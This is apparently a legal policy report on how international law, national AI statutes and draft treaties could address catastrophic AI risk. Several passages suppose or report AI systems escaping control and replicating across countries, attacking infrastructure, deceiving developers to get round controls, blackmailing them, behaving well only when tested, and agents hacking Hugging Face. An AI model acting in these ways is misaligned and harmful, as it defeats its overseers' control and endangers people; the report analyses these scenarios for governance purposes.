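In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that "scale and effects" distinguish an armed attack from lesser violence. According to International Law Blog (2026), the test does not depend on the type of weapon or the attacker's intentions, and Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. Roscini (2026) also argues in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that Article 51 applies to any weapon, including AI. If a government used an AI system to disable another country's air traffic control and hundreds of people died, the victim could defend itself as if the attacker had used missiles.

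Training a model has no such effects. It takes place on the developer's own computers and harms nobody abroad unless something goes wrong. Even building a weapon is not an armed attack, and a company training a commercial product is further still from attacking anyone. The Court held in the same judgment that international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself, unless the state has accepted a limit.

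Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces burned in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

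This test suits an army massing at a border. A system that might escape within hours of being switched on would give no such warning, so a supporter of early action could argue that an attack is imminent whenever the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, asserts that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against projects to build such systems. But the last chance to prevent an attack only bears on how early a state may respond to it. If neither the company nor its government plans an attack, the state has none to respond to, unless the system's own actions count as one.

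State practice also offers little support for preventive self-defence. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States has claimed a wider right of preventive self-defence since the September 11 attacks. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes that doctrine as legally contested, but as at least an attempt to interpret the rules rather than discard them.

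A government might also quote the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. But they were discussing which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, and did not suggest that a threat to survival creates that right without an attack.

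### An AI system that attacks on its own initiative

Suppose the system does escape and shuts down hospitals and power stations in a neighbouring country, killing thousands of people. The scale and effects would match those of an armed attack, but no state would have launched it.

The nearest comparison is a terrorist attack. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the controversial "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under it, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state group may use force against the group in another country without that country's consent, if the government there will not or cannot deal with the threat. A lawyer could try to apply the doctrine to an AI system instead of a group.

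The objection is that the effects test measures how serious an attack is, not whether a deadly event counts as an attack. The Chernobyl accident spread radiation across much of Europe in 1986, and no government claimed a right of self-defence against the Soviet Union. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice asked whether a missile and mines had been aimed at American ships, which suggests that purpose may matter. An AI system that picks out a power grid and disables it is more like an attacker than a reactor is, so the comparison with terrorists might succeed, though no court has ruled on it.

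Even then, force would have to be necessary and proportionate. The victim state would first have to ask the host government to switch the system off, and most governments would willingly try. If the system had already copied itself to computers in forty countries, bombing one data centre would not stop it, so the strike would be hard to call necessary.

The known incidents, such as the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, are nowhere near this level.

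### Sabotage short of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They might begin with spying, then have insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres' cooling systems and nearby power plants, and eventually turn to wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that the threat of sabotage could become a stable deterrent if states took the right precautions.

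This theory describes how states would behave but does not make that behaviour lawful. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber sabotage does not amount to a use of force, so a state need not justify it as self-defence, though other restraints still apply, including the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a borderline example. Many lawyers think it was a use of force, but no state has said so.

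Missiles are a clear case. When Iran bombarded the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, hitting data centres among other targets, it started an international armed conflict with both countries, as Just Security explains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

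### Necessity and the Danube dams

Necessity fits an accident better than self-defence does, because it doesn't require an attack. It excuses a state for breaking an international obligation in an emergency. Under Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the breach must be the "only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community.

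A state can plead necessity against a country that has done nothing wrong. Countermeasures are non-violent breaches meant to make a lawbreaking state comply, and *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out that they do not justify infringing the rights of an innocent third state, while necessity might. This matters for AI because it is uncertain whether a government breaks any rule by letting a company train a dangerous model.

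The leading case on necessity concerns a dam project on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks and power plants at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended its work and later abandoned it, arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the plants and animals of the river plain. In 1997 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the alleged threats amounted to a state of necessity.

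The Court readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the rest of Hungary's case. Hungary had repeatedly spoken of "uncertainties" about the dams and asked for more studies. The judges replied that uncertainty, however serious, could not establish a peril by itself, and that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril' could not suffice". They quoted a report from Hungary's own Academy of Sciences, which said that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring. A government that relied on AI researchers' calls for more safety testing could fail for the same reason, because those calls are good evidence that nobody knows how dangerous a system is.

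The Court added that a distant danger can still be imminent if it is already established as "certain and inevitable". Few people who fear extinction by AI would say it is certain. A researcher who puts the chance at 10%, for example, thinks survival is much more likely.

Hungary also had other options. It could have discharged gravel into the river to stop the bed from sinking, or purified the water for Budapest. The higher cost of purification did not matter. The Court did not need to decide which side's scientists were right.

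In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission (2007) is slightly less strict. It accepts that informed experts may disagree and that some uncertainty about the future does not always defeat the plea, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A lawyer could then argue that the risk itself is the peril. If reliable tests showed a one-in-ten chance that a system would escape next week, people would face a proven and immediate danger, even though escape was unlikely. This is probably the best argument for necessity in an AI case, but it depends on tests that do not yet exist.

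The no-harm rule can apply even when disaster is unlikely, so a state may be entitled to demand safeguards from its neighbour long before it could plead necessity to justify acting unilaterally.

Two further conditions would exclude many of the governments most likely to act. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency, so a state racing to build the same kind of system would struggle to plead it. A state must also have tried lawful alternatives, which under the commentary include co-operation with other states and action through international organisations.

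Necessity does not justify bombing another state's territory. *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (Kajtár, 2021) describes an argument that necessity excuses force against terrorists there. But the International Law Commission left the use of force to other rules, and Article 26 of its articles on state responsibility provides that necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm. The ban on aggression is such a norm, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombing another state's territory as an example.

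That leaves milder action, such as breaking a trade agreement to cut off chip supplies, or hacking to slow a training run without causing physical damage. The acting state may still have to pay compensation, and it must resume complying with its obligations once the danger has passed.

### Threats to the peace

The Security Council has much wider powers than any single state. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a term the Charter does not define. There can be a threat even if there has been no armed attack and nobody has broken the law. If the Council finds one, it can call for provisional measures under Article 40, impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise military action under Article 42. UN members must carry out its binding decisions.

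The Council applied the term to a disease in September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa. Resolution 2177 declared that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no government or army, so an AI system that no human controls could presumably be a threat to the peace too. The Council was partly worried that the disease would cause unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war. A failure of power and food supplies would raise the same concern.

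But the Ebola resolution is a weaker precedent for coercion. The outbreak was undisputed and already under way, and the affected governments had asked for help. The Council mostly urged other states to send aid and lift travel restrictions, and it ordered no sanctions. A government that hosts a profitable AI company would be less welcoming of Council action, and there might be no victims yet.

The Council's treatment of Iran is a closer precedent. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, although nobody had shown that Iran had a bomb. Resolution 1540 also addressed weapons that terrorists might acquire. If the Council can stop a dual-use programme because of what it might lead to, it can in principle order a country to suspend an AI training run.

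In practice the veto would often prevent this. A decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but may vote on enforcement measures. The countries with the most advanced AI projects could therefore block action against them. The United States could veto an order to stop a training run in California, for example, and China could veto one against a laboratory in Beijing.

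The General Assembly can discuss a matter after a veto, and since 2022 it has met automatically to do so. It can also recommend collective action, but its recommendations are not binding, and few states would join a military operation against a nuclear power on the basis of one.

### War on weak evidence

A government rarely knows that force is the only way to save everyone, and a rule that allowed force whenever a government sincerely believed this would be easy to abuse. These are reasons for the law to forbid force, even though that may seem perverse if the belief is true. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. It led an invasion in March, and inspectors found no stockpiles. The main legal justification for the invasion rested on earlier Council resolutions, but the episode shows how badly intelligence services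 can misjudge a secret programme.

The threat from AI would be harder to judge than the threat from chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for nerve gas, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one training a harmless model, and even the developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. If public warnings from the heads of AI companies justified force, any country could attack almost any leading laboratory, and others could attack its laboratories on the same grounds.

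Governments would also have mixed motives. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly on power, and a government might want to prevent that monopoly even if the rival's system were perfectly safe. The government could easily present an attack on a competitor as an effort to protect humanity.

The American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that a state resorting to force must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. She is writing about governments that use AI to help make such decisions. The standard would be useful here too, because under it a government could not justify force by sincere fear alone, though a training run would still not count as an armed attack.

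### The risk that does not materialise

In this case, engineers warn that a new system may escape control, but the company trains it anyway, and no harm results. Suppose a rival state's spies obtain the warnings a month before training begins.

| Possible response | Rule it might break | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the host government | None | Lawful |
| Stop selling the company chips | A trade agreement, if one applies | Necessity possible, unless the agreement already allows it |
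| Hack the training run to slow it down | Ban on coercive interference | Necessity possible but hard to establish |
| Bomb the data centre | Ban on the use of force | Unlawful without the Security Council's authorisation |

The hacking would probably fail the test for necessity. Engineers' warnings that a system "may" escape express the kind of apprehension that the Court found insufficient in Hungary's case. The rival could also pass the warnings to the host government, which may never have seen them. Doing so could expose the spies' source, but a lawful option is still available even if it has drawbacks.

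If the no-harm rule covers AI, a host government that had been told of the danger could no longer claim not to know of it. If it then refused even to investigate, the rival could argue that it had breached the rule and take countermeasures, which must be proportionate and must not involve force.

If the rival bombs the data centre instead, nobody will find out whether the system would have escaped. The rival will say it prevented a catastrophe, and the host will say the rival destroyed a harmless product and killed the people working there. A court would not need to decide who was right, because the rival had not suffered an armed attack and necessity does not excuse the bombing. If the damage was serious enough, the bombing would itself be an armed attack on the host, which could lawfully use force in its own defence.

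## Catastrophic risk as a defined term in legislation

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define very large harms from AI and impose duties on the companies that might cause them. The EU's term is "systemic risk", and the three American states use "catastrophic risk". None of the definitions mentions human extinction.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry a systemic risk. The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no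 minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

The Act does use a number to decide which models to examine. It presumes a model is advanced enough if the company used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, the same figure used for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models trained with less computing.

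The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and from August 2026 the Commission can fine companies for breaching them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but left these duties unchanged.

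Companies that sign a July 2025 code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They must always examine four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes such as deception and self-replication.

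The reporting duty is less clear. A "serious incident" under the Act includes a single death, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. If a model escapes a test and harms nobody, its developer can argue that no serious incident has occurred, even though a regulator would want to know about the escape.

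### Catastrophic risk in California

California's legislature first tried a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) treats as a significant early attempt to regulate advanced models. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties, without giving a number, and at least $500 million of damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

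A year later he signed a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets three conditions.

1. The developer's model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people.
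2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and any "lawful activity of the federal government". A lawful military operation that used the model would therefore not count, however many people it killed.

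The comparison with human crimes avoids the problem that nobody can be convicted under international criminal law if an AI system kills people without human direction. California's courts would only have to ask what crime the conduct would be if a person had done it. But murder depends on a state of mind, so a judge would have to decide what intentions to assume the imaginary person had.

Most of the duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious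 injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

### How New York weakened its law

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter act, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), usually called the RAISE Act. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. A large developer could not release a model, or use it internally for anything except development and testing, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

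Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

The rewritten version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a lower casualty threshold than the original bill but adds the single-incident test. The rewrite also removes the ban on unreasonable risk and the provision for injunctions, and cuts the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

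| Law | Term | Minimum harm | Training compute | Main restriction on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | Over 10^25 (presumption) | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26 | None |
| New York, 2025 version | Critical harm | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26, costing over $100 million | No release at unreasonable risk |
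| New York, 2026 version | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Over 10^26 | Developer must file a disclosure statement |

No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement, which makes the statement a little like a licence. But the statute requires it to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

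New York's rewrite also narrowed what companies must report. The 2025 version covered any case in which a model acted without a user's request in a way that gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have qualified. Under the definition California and New York now share, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

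### Illinois and federal pre-emption

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. The bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the result as an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), instead describes it as "a de facto national compliance standard", because companies will want to operate in all three states. "National standard" fits the definitions better, but the audit requirements and reporting deadlines are closer to a patchwork.

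Congress could override all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. A House draft from June would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The same month, OpenAI proposed putting the states' rules into federal law before pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

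Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September draft from Senate negotiators went further. It would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would be stronger than anything in the three state laws, which were still law when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed them in October. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

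### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

These laws avoid several problems that make older categories hard to use. They bind companies directly, whereas most international law reaches companies only through governments. A regulator does not have to find a victim or prove that anyone intended harm. A California company that breaks its own safety framework violates the law even if nothing goes wrong, so a court would not need to decide whether a system could have escaped.

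The California law also protects safety staff who report dangers. A large developer must let them report anonymously inside the company, and no frontier developer may punish them for telling the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Other engineers must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

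### A threshold of 50 people

Under California's threshold, an accident that killed 51 people would trigger the same duties as the extinction of all eight billion. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, but the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

A low threshold is useful because it requires a company to start assessing a danger long before it could threaten everyone. However, the definition does not specify how to weigh probability against severity. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people means six expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000. Yet a company could call the first risk "material" and dismiss the second as too remote. The no-harm rule in international law treats a small chance of disaster as significant, and a court could read "material" the same way, but the statute does not require it to.

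Nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 and its annual chance of a large radiation release is below one in a million. Operators in France and Britain must also prove that their plants are safe. California instead lets each AI developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how it will respond to them. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore has more ways to break the law than a careless one that promises little.

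Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate the chance that an AI system will escape, so a developer could not show that it had met a statutory limit of, for example, one in a million.

### The reckless developer

Suppose engineers at a large California company warn management in writing that a new system may escape, and management trains it anyway. Management has broken the law if the company's framework promised to stop in such circumstances, but may have complied fully if the framework left the decision to management. A false public statement that the system was safe would be a separate violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

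Safety staff could take the warnings to the attorney general before training began. But SB 53 only lets the attorney general sue for a fine, so the state would need another law to get an injunction against the training. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but mainly once the model is on the EU market. Neither power would help if the system escaped during training and killed millions of people.

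New York's law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that sells to the public would lose many customers by avoiding New York, California and the EU, but one that trained a system elsewhere for its own research would lose much less.

### The gradual loss of control

The single-incident test probably excludes the case in which banks, armies, ministries and power companies hand their decisions to AI over several years. Because people give up control themselves, no model evades it, and there may be no deaths or property damage. The 2025 version of New York's act had no single-incident test, but it still required deaths, injuries or financial damage from one developer's use, storage or release of a model.

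The EU's definition fits better because it covers foreseeable harm to society as a whole and does not require an incident. However, it concerns risks that come from a particular model's capabilities, and the code of practice describes loss of control in terms of a single model. Each developer could truthfully report that its engineers can still shut its model down, even if the country could no longer accept the harm a shutdown would cause.

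### Whether the terms could become international standards

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to investment and national sovereignty. The American laws also draw on international standards. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate these standards, and a state agency must consider the thresholds in them when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

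These laws are weak evidence of customary international law. The legislators were making domestic policy and did not claim that international law obliged them to act. The United States' practice is also inconsistent, since its president opposes the sort of laws that three of its largest states have passed. The conclusions on custom annexed to the UN General Assembly's 2018 resolution allow a court to give less weight to a country's practice when it varies. A general principle of law would need support from legal systems around the world, and one European and three American statutes fall well short of that.

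Influence through due diligence is more realistic, because courts already use non-binding standards to decide how much care a state must take. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Behrens and Özcan explain that many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are not binding and leave the exact risk limits to national regulators, who follow the standards anyway. Under a similar standard for AI, every government could be expected to require risk assessments, published frameworks and incident reports, while each country chose its own casualty threshold. If the no-harm rule covers AI, a government that required none of these would struggle to argue that it had taken enough care.

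If a developer had reported serious incidents to California, the United States could not easily argue to an injured country that the danger was unforeseeable. California may pass the reports to the federal government, and international law treats the acts of a country's regional officials as acts of the country.

A common standard could also set expectations too low. A government might copy California's law and argue that it had met its duty of due diligence. But the required care increases with the danger, so rules written for accidents that kill 51 people may not be enough for one that could kill everybody. A court would still have to work out the stricter standard with little help from these statutes, which rarely forbid a company to build anything.

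## A treaty ban on dangerous AI development

A treaty could make it unlawful to develop certain AI systems, whatever the developer's purpose and even if nobody is harmed. International law has few rules of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention allows dangerous work if its purpose is peaceful, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but not their development. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer precedent because it forbids every nuclear explosion, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging a canal, but it has never entered into force. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol forbids cloning human beings for any reason. Nuclear explosions and human cloning are fairly easy to identify, but nobody can yet tell in advance which training runs are dangerous.

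A treaty banning dangerous AI development would bind states, which would then have to impose the ban on companies and researchers through national law. The ban would apply whether or not a developer acted intentionally or recklessly, and a government could act before training began.

### The Scher draft

One of the most detailed draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They released it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would promise not to build it. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, they would also promise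 not to allow work that "materially advance[s]" towards it.

The draft turns this promise into limits on the number of computing operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

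The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The draft presumes that any training run that exceeds the limits without permission aims at superintelligence, so a company could not defend itself by showing that it only wanted a better translation program. A technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

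To enforce the limits, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and move it to a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small, undeclared cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold but would find it hard to cross the higher one.

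These limits would soon become useless if research continued freely. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

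### Inspection and enforcement

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the executive council that runs the agreement. Inspectors would work inside data centres, measure their power use and rerun some computations to check what the operators had declared. They would also interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make these interviews plausible. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum in other member countries.

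A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, let a council of 15 members, ten of them elected, order an inspection by majority vote. The United States and China might well refuse to join on those terms. The later draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries' intelligence services carry out their own checks.

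The enforcement article is legally the weakest part. It begins with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort it lets a member sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Members would agree not to treat this as aggression. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state outside it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter duties prevail over those in any other treaty. The draft could safely provide for sanctions among its members, but members using force against an outsider would still need Security Council authorisation or have to be acting in self-defence.

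A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. It could still be targeted afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these barriers to withdrawal may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They also admit that their thresholds are guesses, that no political will for the agreement exists yet, and that it would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. Another weakness has become more serious since they wrote. The draft mainly controls training, because in mid-2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. By November 2026, METR was attributing much of Anthropic's faster progress to the use of AI in research. If people are still allowed to run such models, they could use them to do the banned research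 in secret. The draft's commentary warns that controlling the use of models would require much more invasive monitoring.

### An agency or a framework convention

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed a less sweeping arrangement in his 2021 article *Weapons of Mass Disruption*. States would still do most of the regulating, while an International Artificial Intelligence Agency would co-ordinate them and enforce a few global red lines, particularly against weaponising AI and against systems that nobody can control or contain. He modelled the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons.

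These red lines address the danger more directly than a limit on computing power would, and they would leave most research unrestricted. But the agency would have to decide which systems are uncontrollable. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no comparable way to measure whether an AI system can be controlled.

An agency could start work before governments agree on any limits. The IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

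States could also begin with a framework convention, which sets a common aim, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, and leaves binding limits until later. This worked quickly for the ozone layer. The 1985 convention required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol required them two years later. On climate change, governments adopted a convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

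The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. A similar rule would be particularly useful for AI. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls by two thirds each year, a limit that takes eight years to amend would soon stop working. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold at once for up to 30 days, and the council would then have to approve the change. However, the United States and China alone could amend the agreement and bind every other member, which would give countries such as India or Brazil good reason to object.

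Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty that resembles a framework convention. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. Starting this way seems more realistic, but it gives developers more time to build the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

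### Compute, capability or behaviour

The hardest part of drafting a ban is defining what it covers. A definition based on computing power is the easiest to apply, since a company and an inspector can both estimate the number of operations before training starts. But that number is only a rough guide to danger. A large training run on weather data may be harmless, while a new method might produce a dangerous system with far fewer operations.

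Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their limits on capability, which matters most, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If inspectors have to wait until a finished system proves able to destroy humanity, the treaty has already failed. Negotiators could choose an earlier warning sign, such as the ability to automate AI research, but today's leading models may already show it, which is also a problem for the Sanders-Casar bill.

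A treaty could instead forbid developers to keep or release a system that behaves in certain ways. It could ban systems that escape a test environment or blackmail their developers, which are Volker Türk's examples of systems that are too powerful. A court can decide whether a model escaped more easily than whether it is superintelligent. But behaviour, like capability, can be observed only once training is under way, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an attack during a test counts, such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and whether to ban only the model responsible or also every model built on it.

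A combination would work better than any one of these. Computing power could determine which companies must apply for permission, and tests during training could determine whether they may continue. The Scher draft does this between its two thresholds, where the technical body can halt a run if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. Governments could take the same approach to larger runs if they wanted to regulate them instead of banning them.

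### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. More generally,

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p),

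where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower score is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models score below 0.8, the range in which Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cyber security began to emerge. He wants developers to agree not to pass shared thresholds until researchers can understand and monitor their models better.

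For a treaty, this measure has a clear advantage over counting operations. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its model reaches the limit sooner and the company has to stop. Inspectors could also check the score repeatedly during training.

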